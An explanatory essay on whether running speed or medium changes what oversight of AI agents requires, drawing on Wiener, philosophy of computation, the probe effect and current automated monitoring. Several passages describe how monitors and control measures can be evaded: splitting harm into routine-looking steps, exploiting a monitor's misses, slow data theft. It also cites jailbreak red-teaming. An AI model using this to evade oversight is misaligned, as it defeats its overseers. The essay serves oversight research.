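# Does the speed or medium of running a computation change what oversight requires?

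## What does it take to oversee a running computation?

Oversight of an AI system is people's ability to know what the system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. Each run they oversee is one execution of a model, from its input to its last output or action. Two runs of the same model can take seconds or, on slower equipment, hours, and can leave behind pages of written reasoning or only an answer. Engineers mostly choose the equipment and the amount of written reasoning for cost and performance, and the people who supervise the system have to work with the result. The question of whether such choices change what supervisors must do is about sixty years older than today's language models.

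### How a model runs

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer mixes information from different positions in the text and multiplies the numbers by weights, which are fixed values set during training. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating a hundred-word paragraph takes about 130 repetitions of this process.

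Models learn patterns from large amounts of data, and no programmer writes the rules that their layers follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred independent experts, says that models' inner workings remain poorly understood. Many recent models also generate intermediate steps before they answer, which has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. When those steps are text, they are called a chain of thought, and the model generates them in the same loop as any other text.

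An agent is this loop plus a program that acts on the model's output. The program checks the output for requests in an agreed format, such as a command to run or a message to send. It carries out each request, adds the result to the text, and lets the model continue. The arithmetic inside the model is the same, but some of the tokens now lead to actions outside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that because agents act on their own, people have less opportunity to step in before a failure causes harm.

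### Three kinds of speed, two kinds of medium

"Fast" can refer to any of three quantities. Delay is the time one step takes, such as producing one token. Throughput is the total output per second across all copies of a model running at once. Serial steps are those that must happen one after another because each needs the previous result.

The length of a run and the total output can change independently, as some invented round numbers show. Suppose a model needs 0.02 seconds per token and a task takes 10,000 tokens. The run lasts 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 seconds. If a thousand copies work on a thousand such tasks, they produce 50,000 tokens per second together, but each run still lasts 200 seconds. The time available to stop a single bad run is unchanged, but anyone who must read everything has a thousand times more to read. An engineer could truthfully call the system "twice as fast" after any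 of three changes. Halving the delay per token cuts the run to 100 seconds. Getting the model to finish in 5,000 tokens does the same and also halves the amount of text to inspect. Doubling the number of copies doesn't change the length of each run.

Operators often process many users' requests together on one chip, which raises throughput but makes each user wait a little longer. Adding chips does not remove serial steps, because the model cannot compute the 500th token of a text before the 499th. For agents, much of the delay may come from outside the model, such as from a slow website or a long software test.

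"Medium" is ambiguous too. It can mean the material or device that carries out the computation, such as a digital chip, an analogue circuit or living neurons. It can also mean the form in which a system holds its intermediate results, as words or as activations. An engineer can change either one without changing the other. A model moved to another maker's chips still writes its chain of thought in words, and a model on the old chips can be designed to carry its reasoning forward in activations without writing it out (latent reasoning). An ordinary language model uses both forms. It does all the work of producing a token in activations, and the new information it passes to the next step is the chosen token. Models also store activations from earlier tokens to avoid repeating work, but anyone with the weights and the text can in principle recompute them.

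### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave the classic statement of the worry that machines might be too fast to supervise. He gave it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener granted that people may in principle be unable to build a machine whose behavior they could not comprehend "sooner or later". But nothing guarantees that they will understand the machine in less time than it needs to do its work, and if they don't, their criticism will come too late to matter. He wrote that people can lose effective control "by the very slowness of our human actions", like a driver who sees a wall but cannot brake in time.

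A working off switch is not enough for oversight, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia. A patient with the illness may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because they get no sense of their body's position. An operator can likewise be fully able to turn a machine off but lack the information needed to decide when. Wiener concluded that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

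One of Wiener's examples complicates the usual reading of the lecture. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and a huge stock of unsalable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He failed because the information reached him too late, not because he reacted too slowly. Wiener wrote that problems of this sort arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is faster. On that account, the danger comes from a mismatch in time scale between the process and its supervisors, and a very fast process is only the most familiar case.

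Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Samuel had a stake in the matter because he had written a checkers program that learned from experience. Wiener had argued that IBM's learning checkers machines escaped their programmer's complete control, since they could beat that person after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Samuel replied, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. The version of the quoted sentence in *The Original AI Doomer*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter piece on the exchange, also includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

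Wiener had anticipated this argument. His lecture opens with the same saying about machines and the conclusion people often draw from it, that a machine is always open to human interference. Samuel defends the saying but does little to support the conclusion. Even if every aim in a machine comes from its programmer, as Samuel claims, the bottle factory still ruins its owner, because it does exactly what he put in and he finds out too late. The saying is also a poor fit for language models, since nobody specifies the rules by which they pick the next token.

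Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which comments on an earlier and more cheerful paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". That judgment is hard to fault for the computers of 1981. But by Samuel's own account, they were used mainly to store and process information, so their record is weak evidence about machines that act on their own conclusions.

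### Four conditions of oversight

Together, Wiener's examples illustrate four things a supervisor needs: access to what happens, an understanding of it, enough time, and the means to act. A small case shows how each can fail even when the others don't.

A manager tells an agent to tidy a company's shared drive by deleting duplicates and gathering the contracts in one folder. The agent lists the folders, opens some files, and after a few minutes issues a command that deletes a folder named "scans_old". The folder held the only signed copies of forty contracts. What would an employee need to prevent or repair the loss?

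She needs access to a record of what was done. She can find the deletion if the surrounding program logs every command, but not if she gets only a closing message that the drive is now tidy.

She also needs to understand what she finds. The line in the log is readable, but it looks like routine cleanup to anyone who does not know what the folder held. The agent's chain of thought might help if it mentions that the scans look like duplicates of other files. It might also mislead her. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* cautions that written reasoning does not always represent how a model arrived at its decision.

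She also needs time to act. The deletion takes a fraction of a second, so unless a gate holds the command until somebody has checked it, she will only find out afterwards. And she needs the means to act, such as permission to stop the agent or a backup to restore from. A backup also gives her more time. If the company keeps deleted files for thirty days, the loss does not become final for a month, and checking the log weekly would be enough. But if the agent had emailed the folder to a stranger, a backup could not undo the disclosure.

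When somebody is watching a run, oversight can prevent irreversible harm only if *n* + *u* + *a* < *h*, where *n* is the time people need to notice a sign of trouble, *u* the time to understand it, *a* the time to act, and *h* the time from the first sign to the harm. A faster agent shortens *h* when the harm depends on the agent's own next steps, but hardly changes it when the timing depends on an outside limit, such as the thirty days of the backup. Better tools for reading the log shorten *n* and *u*.

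### Oversight, control and the tools for them

Writers on AI do not agree on terminology. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that policy documents mix up "oversight" and "control", and propose to separate them. Control, in their scheme, is operational, and people put it in place before a system acts or exercise it while the system acts, in order to prevent failures. Oversight belongs to policy and governance, or comes after the fact, and often serves to detect failures, repair them, or create incentives against future ones. They allow for "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and intervenes, but say that any oversight that prevents harm has to work through some form of control. They call the two together "supervision".

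They would count the employee who must approve each deletion as part of a control system, and the same employee reading the log the next morning as doing oversight. Here "oversight" covers both, which makes it close to their "supervision". The broader usage suits a question about speed because a change of speed can move a case from one of their categories to the other. If the agent is slow enough, the employee reads the log before the deletion happens and can still stop it.

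Manheim and Homewood are not optimistic about human supervision in real time, for two reasons. First, some systems are too fast. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, so engineers set strict limits in advance, which they can do because they can specify the whole system and the situations it will meet. Second, some systems are too hard to understand at any speed. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, even the program's developers often do not understand what the change will do. More time helps with the first problem but may not help with the second. They also warn that a person who merely approves an automated system's decisions can provide only the appearance of oversight.

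Where no better measure exists, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers see 90 percent of an agent's actions, recognize 80 percent of the harmful ones they see, and can repair half of the harm they recognize, they repair 36 percent of the total harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). The three rates correspond roughly to access, understanding and the means to act. Time is not a separate factor, so reviewing too late would have to be counted as lower detection or remediation.

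Monitoring is the most common tool. A monitor is a person or program that examines a run and raises an alert or blocks an action. It can look at a system's inputs, outputs, chain of thought or internal computation, and it can be as simple as a filter that checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports that nearly all leading systems are monitored, though with varying rigor. It also warns that monitors make mistakes, that adversaries can attack them, and that training a system against a monitor's verdicts can make the monitor less reliable.

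Mechanistic interpretability (interpretability for short) is the study of how a model works inside: which patterns of activations stand for which concepts, and how those patterns affect the output. In terms of the four conditions, its aim is to turn access to the numbers into an understanding of them. Some developers already use it to supplement their safety tests and to monitor models as they run. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* adds that it remains unclear how much the newer techniques improve on simpler methods.

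A control argument is a case that people can use a system safely even if its aims are bad, because monitors and gates would catch and stop its harmful acts in time. For the file-tidying agent, we would assume that the agent wants to destroy the contracts, whether or not it does, and try to show that it could not get the deletion past the gate. In practice, the monitors may be people working with weaker AI models that they have more reason to trust. The argument depends on all four conditions, and it depends on the speed of the run because the harmful acts must be stopped in time.

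## Does a computation change when it runs faster or slower?

Suppose an engineer moves the file-tidying agent to equipment that runs it a thousand times slower. The employee watching it gains time. Is she still watching the same system? A simple argument suggests that she is, and that slowing a system therefore makes it neither safer nor more dangerous:

1. The steps of a computation and their order make it the computation it is. How long they take and what material carries them out do not matter.
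2. Slowing a run leaves the steps and their order alone.
3. So the slowed run gives the same outputs.
4. So whatever made the system safe or unsafe has not changed.

Slowing a run doesn't change its steps, provided that nothing outside the run can interfere, so most of this invariance argument holds up. Its last line does not, because identical outputs can be harmless at one speed and dangerous at another.

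### What counts as the same computation

The first premise rests on what philosophers call medium independence. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, traces one version of it to John Haugeland's 1985 work on formal systems, in which people or machines move tokens according to rules. His model case is chess, which two people on opposite penthouses could really play with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters and sixty-four rooftops. Billiards is different, because the size and texture of the equipment are part of the game. Digital computers are like chess. They are electronic only for reasons of speed, size and practicality, according to the Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, and in theory somebody could build one from sealing wax or glass beads.

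Similarly, two people who exchange chess moves by post for a year can play exactly the same game that two others finish in five minutes. But pace matters in games with a clock, because a player who runs out of time can lose with moves that would have won if played faster.

Williams distinguishes Gualtiero Piccinini's sense of "medium independence" from Haugeland's. Piccinini starts from a physical device and leaves out the details that make no difference to the rule it follows. A chip's exact voltages don't matter as long as its circuits can distinguish a 1 from a 0. But timing can't always be left out. Piccinini took the notion from work on nerve impulses, where many kinds of nerve cell have in common the pattern of their impulses in time. Morse code is similar. It can be sent with a lamp or a whistle, but a dash differs from a dot only in its length. The message is preserved if everything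 is sent at half speed, but garbled if only some of the signals are slowed.

Some philosophers deny that all computation is medium-independent. Corey Maley's counterexample, as Williams reports it, is the differential analyzer, a mechanical calculator whose moving parts represent the quantities in an equation by how far they turn or shift. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *the case against medium independence* (2024), objects that a medium-independent system never gets the most processing out of its material, which matters for brains because their energy is scarce. Neither objection has much force for an ordinary digital chip, whose designers accept less processing to get reliable 1s and 0s.

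For everyday software, the first premise comes close to describing how programming works. In *Absolutely positively on time*, Lee (2005), an electrical engineer at Berkeley, complains that a program in a language such as C or Java defines the order of actions but not their timing. The theory behind these languages treats a computation as a finite series of state changes that turns one string of bits into another, without specifying how long any change takes.

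### When slowing a run changes its steps

A run is closed if nothing it depends on can change after it starts. Closed runs satisfy the second premise. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey (1987) observe in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay* that an ordinary program that does one thing at a time will always follow the same path to the same result when given the same input. Generating a reply to a single prompt is a closed run if the software makes the same random choices each time. Apart from the effects of small rounding differences, the model will produce the same tokens whether it takes a second or an hour.

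An open run takes in new information from sources whose timing doesn't depend on the run's speed. Most agents' runs are open. Suppose the file-tidying agent normally needs five minutes, and its login to the shared drive expires after an hour. At a thousandth of the speed, it needs 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. In that time the login expires and colleagues rename some folders, so the agent gets an error message where the fast run got a list of files. The model then processes different text and may act differently. An employee who approves the agent based on the slow run has not seen what it would have done at full speed.

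A program that reads a clock while it runs is taking outside input, even if it takes no other, so its result can depend on how fast it runs. For example, a route-planning program that searches for ten seconds and then returns the best route so far may return a worse route on slower equipment.

Lee was complaining about deadlines in embedded software, which reads sensors and drives machinery. An airbag controller that reaches the right decision a second late has failed, even though every step was correct. Broman, Edwards and Lee write in *Precision Timed Infrastructure* that timing is part of correctness in systems of this kind, and that safety may depend on meeting deadlines every time. Slowing such a system down can itself cause harm.

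An engineer can make the second premise hold by slowing everything else along with the agent. If the office is simulated, so that the drive, the login and the colleagues are all software, the agent could not detect a thousandfold slowdown of the whole simulation. This doesn't work in a real office because nobody can slow the human colleagues.

### The probe effect

Programs that run side by side are open to each other, and this produces a fault that tends to vanish when somebody looks for it. MIT's *Reading 19* (2017), from a course on software construction, illustrates it with two cash machines, A and B, that share one account. To deposit a dollar, a machine reads the balance, adds 1 and writes the result back. If both machines make a deposit at nearly the same moment, the outcome depends on how their steps interleave:

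| Step | B starts after A finishes | B starts before A finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 0 | A reads 0 |
| 2 | A adds 1 | B reads 0 |
| 3 | A writes 1 | A adds 1 |
| 4 | B reads 1 | B adds 1 |
| 5 | B adds 1 | A writes 1 |
| 6 | B writes 2 | B writes 1 |

Each machine performs the same three steps in the same order in both columns, but in the right-hand column a customer loses a dollar. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first.

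In the course's version, each machine repeatedly deposits a dollar and withdraws it, so the balance should be zero at the end of the day, but often it isn't. To find out why, a programmer might add a line that prints the balance after every transaction. Printing is often 100 to 1,000 times slower than the other operations, so each machine now spends nearly all its time printing and rarely reads or writes the balance at the same time as the other. The balance then comes out at zero every time, but the fault is still in the program and can return when something else changes the timing.

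This is the probe effect, a term that dates back at least to *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (Gait, 1986). Pausing one process to examine it has the same effect as printing, because the others carry on without it or wait for it. Delays can also expose faults, so testers sometimes insert them at random. *Tracing and its observer effect on concurrency* describes experiments with a tool that records what Java programs do as they run. The overhead of recording significantly changed how the programs' parallel parts behaved, and the paper argues that the evenness of the slowdown is an underrated factor. That fits the Morse example, where a slowdown alters the pattern only if it is uneven.

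The same thing can happen with AI agents. Two agents might edit the same settings file while a monitor holds each of the first agent's commands for two seconds to check it. That delay could keep the agents from overwriting each other's changes during a month of trials. If the company then removes the monitor because the trials went well, the overwriting begins. This can happen even if neither agent noticed the monitor, so a difference in behavior between monitored and unmonitored runs is not by itself evidence of deception.

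LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey worked around the probe effect with a system that recorded the order in which processes used each shared item, and enforced that order when the program ran again. A programmer could then add print statements or pause a process for as long as they liked, and the program would still follow its original course. The recording had to add little running time, or it would have disturbed the original run. An early version roughly tripled the running time of an equation-solving program on 64 processors, but they later reduced the added time to below 1 percent. Their result supports the first premise of the invariance argument, because once they had fixed the order of events, the duration no longer affected the program's course.

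### Same outputs, different danger

Two runs of a program can produce the same outputs without being equally safe, even when the program runs in isolation. Suppose a thief has stolen a company's password file, which stores each password only in scrambled form. The thief's program goes through all 26⁸ (about 209 billion) strings of eight lowercase letters in alphabetical order, scrambling each one and looking for a match. The program reads no clock and shares nothing with other processes, so it will find the same passwords at any speed.

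The company discovers the theft after a week and resets every password. At ten billion guesses per second, the program finished the whole list in 21 seconds, and the thief has had nearly the whole week to use the results. At a thousand guesses per second, the list would take more than six and a half years, so the program has tried about 0.3 percent of it by the reset, and almost everything it finds after that will be useless. In the inequality *n* + *u* + *a* < *h*, the left side is one week in both cases, but the harm arrives within seconds at the faster speed and, for most of the passwords, would have taken months or years at the slower one.

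A slower program can be more dangerous than a fast one. Suppose the thief has no stolen file and must try passwords on the company's login page, which raises an alarm after more than five failures in ten minutes. A fast program sets off the alarm at once, but one that makes an attempt every three minutes never does, and it gets through the 5,000 most common passwords in ten and a half days. A rule that doesn't depend on pace, such as locking the account after ten failures in total, would protect the company here.

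### Is a slow mind still a mind?

Philosophers argued over a version of this question about minds in the 1980s. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. One objection was that the man would be absurdly slow. Searle replied that speed was irrelevant, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

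Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and Dennett thinks we may therefore call the fast one a mind but not the slow one. He also mocks an imaginary defender of Reagan's missile shield who insists that the right software is feasible, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

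Dennett thinks that only speed relative to the surroundings counts, and that no threshold of raw speed produces a mind. In a universe where the events that matter unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. This reply is in the spirit of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of, because what a state does includes what it does in time to make a difference.

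Tim Maudlin disagreed in 1989, arguing that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages. This seems right about understanding, but it doesn't answer the point about the missile shield, which would hold even if no program had ever had a mind.

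Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, respond to Searle's room with a parallel story about a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet makes such waves, yet the room stays pitch-black. A critic in the 1860s might have taken this as a refutation of Maxwell. But the magnet is oscillating too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and its waves are too long and too weak for human eyes to see. The Churchlands agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that seeing no understanding in such a room is poor evidence about whether following rules can amount to understanding. Steven Pinker later emphasized speed, arguing that people no longer recognize a process when it is slowed far enough.

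The analogy is imperfect, because a slower magnet makes a physically different wave, while a slower closed run goes through the same steps. But Pinker's version still applies to supervisors. If an agent copies a customer database at one record a minute, a supervisor who occasionally checks the log will see a few routine lookups. The log records the whole theft, but nobody has seen enough of it at once to recognize it.

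### Minds that are only faster

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The simplest example of a speed superintelligence would be an emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom estimates that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He also says that a dropped teacup would seem to it to fall for several hours, although a one-meter fall would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter. If a supervisor took ten minutes to deal with an alert,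 the emulation would have the equivalent of about ten weeks to think.

If speed were the only difference, people could in principle follow everything the emulation thought, given enough years to read the transcript. Slowing it to human speed would then restore ordinary human supervision. This would not work for a quality superintelligence, because its reasoning might be beyond people at any speed.

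But an emulation that deals with the ordinary world is an open run, so the invariance argument does not apply to it. An emulation that waits an hour for a teacup to land gets far less new information per thought than the person whose brain was copied, and would soon think different things. The summary suggests that such a mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world, where events could keep pace with its thoughts. It also notes that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. Bostrom imagines a mind running at a million times human speed and doing a millennium of work in a day, and such a mind might use the time to design a better one.

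The invariance argument is useful for oversight because it means people can study a closed run at any speed, and what they learn about its steps will hold at every other speed. For an open run, this is true only if the same inputs reach the system in the same order. The argument doesn't determine how much time people will have to respond in either case, because that depends on how the system's pace compares with theirs.

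## How far do models outrun their overseers, and can automated monitors keep up?

To follow a language model's work as it happens, a person has to read as fast as the model writes. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At three quarters of a word per token, the average is about 5.3 tokens a second. Training can't raise this by much. Brysbaert cites Keith Rayner and colleagues, who explained in 2016 that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, because the eye takes in little text at each stop and needs time to move to the next.

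Models write much faster than that. In May 2026 the chipmaker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, at 981 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026). That was 23 times the speed of the median provider, which implies a median of about 43. In August, Cerebras began serving GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, to selected customers at up to 750 tokens a second, according to the company's announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). By October, Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet had set a goal of up to 3,000 tokens a second (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*).

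Dividing these speeds by 5.3 gives the number of people who would have to read at the same time, each taking a different part of the text, to keep pace:

| What is running | Tokens per second | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model at a typical speed | 43 | 8 |
| One model at 100 tokens a second | 100 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at its fastest | 750 | 142 |
| One model at 1,000 tokens a second | 1,000 | 189 |
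| 1,200 agents at 100 tokens a second each | 120,000 | about 22,700 |
| 1,200 agents at 1,000 tokens a second each | 1,200,000 | about 227,000 |

Twelve hundred agents is now a realistic number. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for one set of tests in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on those agents by the outside evaluator METR.

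The ratios are rough. Agents spend part of each run waiting for tools, which gives the reader time to catch up. But the log also includes the files and web pages the agent opened, and people check commands more slowly than they read magazine articles. Hiring enough readers would also cost far more than running the model. Suppose a service charges $10 per million tokens and a reader earns $30 an hour. At 100 tokens a second, a model produces 360,000 tokens in an hour, for which the service charges $3.60. The 19 people needed to read them would earn $570.

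Supervisors can read a random sample instead. If they read one run in a thousand, they have a one in a thousand chance of seeing any particular bad run. If the same fault occurs in a thousand runs, they have a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Sampling is a reasonable way to find a model's recurring faults, but it will rarely stop a single harmful act.

### The timing condition and the control argument

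To meet the timing condition, *n* + *u* + *a* < *h*, people must detect such an act, decide what it means and stop the run before it does lasting harm.

A faster model shortens *h*, though often by a smaller factor than the increase in speed. Suppose the first sign of trouble appears 20 steps before an agent can do lasting harm, and at each step the agent writes 500 tokens and then waits two seconds for a tool. At 100 tokens a second, a step takes seven seconds and *h* is 140 seconds. At 1,000 tokens a second, a step takes two and a half seconds and *h* is 50 seconds. A tenfold increase in speed therefore cuts the time to react by a factor of less than three. At both speeds, a program that needs five seconds can respond in time, but a reviewer who needs ten minutes cannot.

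A control argument, which assumes that the agent's aims are bad, needs four premises for every seriously harmful act within the agent's reach:

1. A monitor sees the act, or the preparations for it.
2. The monitor recognizes what it sees as harmful.
3. This happens early enough to satisfy the timing condition.
4. Somebody, or some program, can then stop the act.

Only the premise about timing depends directly on the speed of a single run. Software writes logs at the pace of the machine, so a fast agent's log can be as complete as a slow one's. Whether a monitor sees an act depends mainly on which runs the operator chose to monitor. Speed affects recognition indirectly, because reviewers have a fixed number of hours. If output grows tenfold and the team doesn't, each page gets a tenth of the attention, and reviewers will miss things they would have recognized before. The ability to stop a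 run depends on permissions and switches, which are the same for fast and slow agents, although a fast agent may have started more processes elsewhere before the order to stop arrives.

A gate holds an action until it has been checked, so the action can't do harm during the check, however long that takes. The control argument then depends on whether every dangerous action goes through the gate and whether the checker can recognize the harmful ones.

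Because the argument assumes an agent with bad aims, a monitor's average detection rate can overstate how reliably it would recognize harm. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of the harmful acts in a test set. An agent that wanted to do harm could look for an act like the remaining 1 percent, or divide the harm into steps that each look routine. Using the agent's own model as the monitor is also a problem, since the monitor may share the agent's flaws. A weaker model may be easier to trust, but it will understand less of what a stronger agent does. A faster monitor would not fix these problems, which have little to do with speed.

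### How automated monitoring works

Because people can't read everything, developers have programs do most of the reading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a system with several stages. Small programs called activation classifiers examine the model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation the further a case goes. The investigators check the agent's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior, and attempts to defeat safeguards. Cases that still look serious go to people.

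OpenAI does not specify how its classifiers work, but the simplest kind, a linear probe, is easy to describe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Engineers find *w* and *b* by training the probe on examples they have labeled harmful or harmless. One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train their probes on an average over a sliding window of tokens. A probe then signals harm only if its scores stay high for a while.

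A probe adds only a tiny amount of arithmetic per token because it uses *x*, which the model has to compute anyway to produce the token. For the same reason, a model can't outrun it. If faster chips double the model's speed, the activations reach the probe twice as fast too.

Automated investigators can keep up because a language model can read many tokens of existing text at once, while it has to write new tokens one at a time. An AI investigator can therefore read a log much faster than the agent wrote it, though it slows down if it writes a long chain of thought before reaching a verdict.

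Human review is the slow step in monitoring. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the timing condition, *n* + *u* is up to an hour, plus however long the activity went on before the system surfaced it. In that hour, an agent generating 100 tokens a second could write 360,000 tokens, and one generating 1,000 a second could write 3.6 million.

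The rule does set a sensible default, because staff who remain unsure have to pause the run. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that it is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This would limit *u* even when everyone is asleep.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference is running a model rather than training it), though this varies considerably between workloads. The company requires monitoring for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and for evaluations, if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it added all use of Astra with tools, because it had found that this model, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities.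 The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it now monitors and said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

Twenty percent is a lot for a company that spends billions on chips, but the cost grows in proportion to the work monitored. If a model produces the same text ten times faster, its monitors still have the same number of tokens to examine, so to keep up they need ten times the computing power for a tenth of the time. A company can buy that computing power, whereas it couldn't hire all the readers in the table.

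Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic reduced the computation needed for a narrower kind of monitoring much further. Their system protects a chatbot against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving information it should withhold, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. The researchers first built a more robust classifier that judges each reply together with the question, which used about 50 percent more computation than their previous one.

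They then put a cheaper classifier, which costs a third as much to run, in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier checks all traffic and passes on about 10 percent. For every dollar it would cost to run the expensive classifier on everything, the cheap one costs 33 cents and the expensive one costs 10, for a total of 43 cents. The first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that, so the next improvement was to replace the cheap classifier with a probe that costs almost nothing.

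The final system uses a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and flags 0.05 percent of traffic. If 23 percent is a fair starting point, the overhead is now about 1 percent (0.23 × 1.5 ÷ 40). Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours, and no attacker found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is better evidence than exists for most monitors, because the testers were trying to get past the system. However, experts outside the official program broke the version without probes, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

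We can't conclude from this that OpenAI could also get by with 1 percent. A dangerous answer about weapons is usually visible in one exchange, but an agent's theft of data may take hundreds of steps, many of them harmless by themselves, and a person or a monitor has to judge them together. OpenAI's investigators also depend partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may become harder to read as models change.

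### Checks before an action and checks after it

In March 2026 OpenAI published a review of the system that monitors the coding agents its own employees use. IT Brief reported that the system had operated for five months and covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported through other channels, and some that they had not. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because the misbehavior that employees notice is likely to be the easiest to spot.

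The March system checked actions after they had happened. Such a check delays nothing and can take the whole run into account, but it can prevent harm only if *h* is long, as it was for the deleted folder with a backup. If an agent posts a password on a public website, a check an hour later may be too late. According to IT Brief, faster monitoring would make the system more valuable for security and could eventually allow it to check actions before they happen.

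Some automated checks already run before a reply or action is complete. The classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues examine each batch of tokens as the model generates it, so they can cut off a dangerous reply before the user has all of it. OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode in Codex, its coding product, in which another model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out. If the action is risky, the reviewing model blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

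Checks of this kind take time, and the faster the model, the larger the proportion by which they lengthen a run. Suppose a run of 20,000 tokens includes ten actions that each need a three-second check, adding 30 seconds in total. At 100 tokens a second, the run takes 200 seconds without the checks, so they lengthen it by 15 percent. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes 20 seconds, and the same checks lengthen it by 150 percent. A company that has just paid for very fast chips will be tempted to remove the checks. If a person has to approve each action and takes ten minutes each time, the run takes more than 100 minutes at either speed, which is why operators reserve human approval for a few kinds of action.

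### False alarms

Automated monitors can read everything, but at high volume even a low error rate creates a lot of work for human reviewers. Suppose a company monitors 10 million runs a day and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. Reviewing those 10,000 false alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,667 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 208 people on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends as well would take more than 290 people, if each works five days a week.

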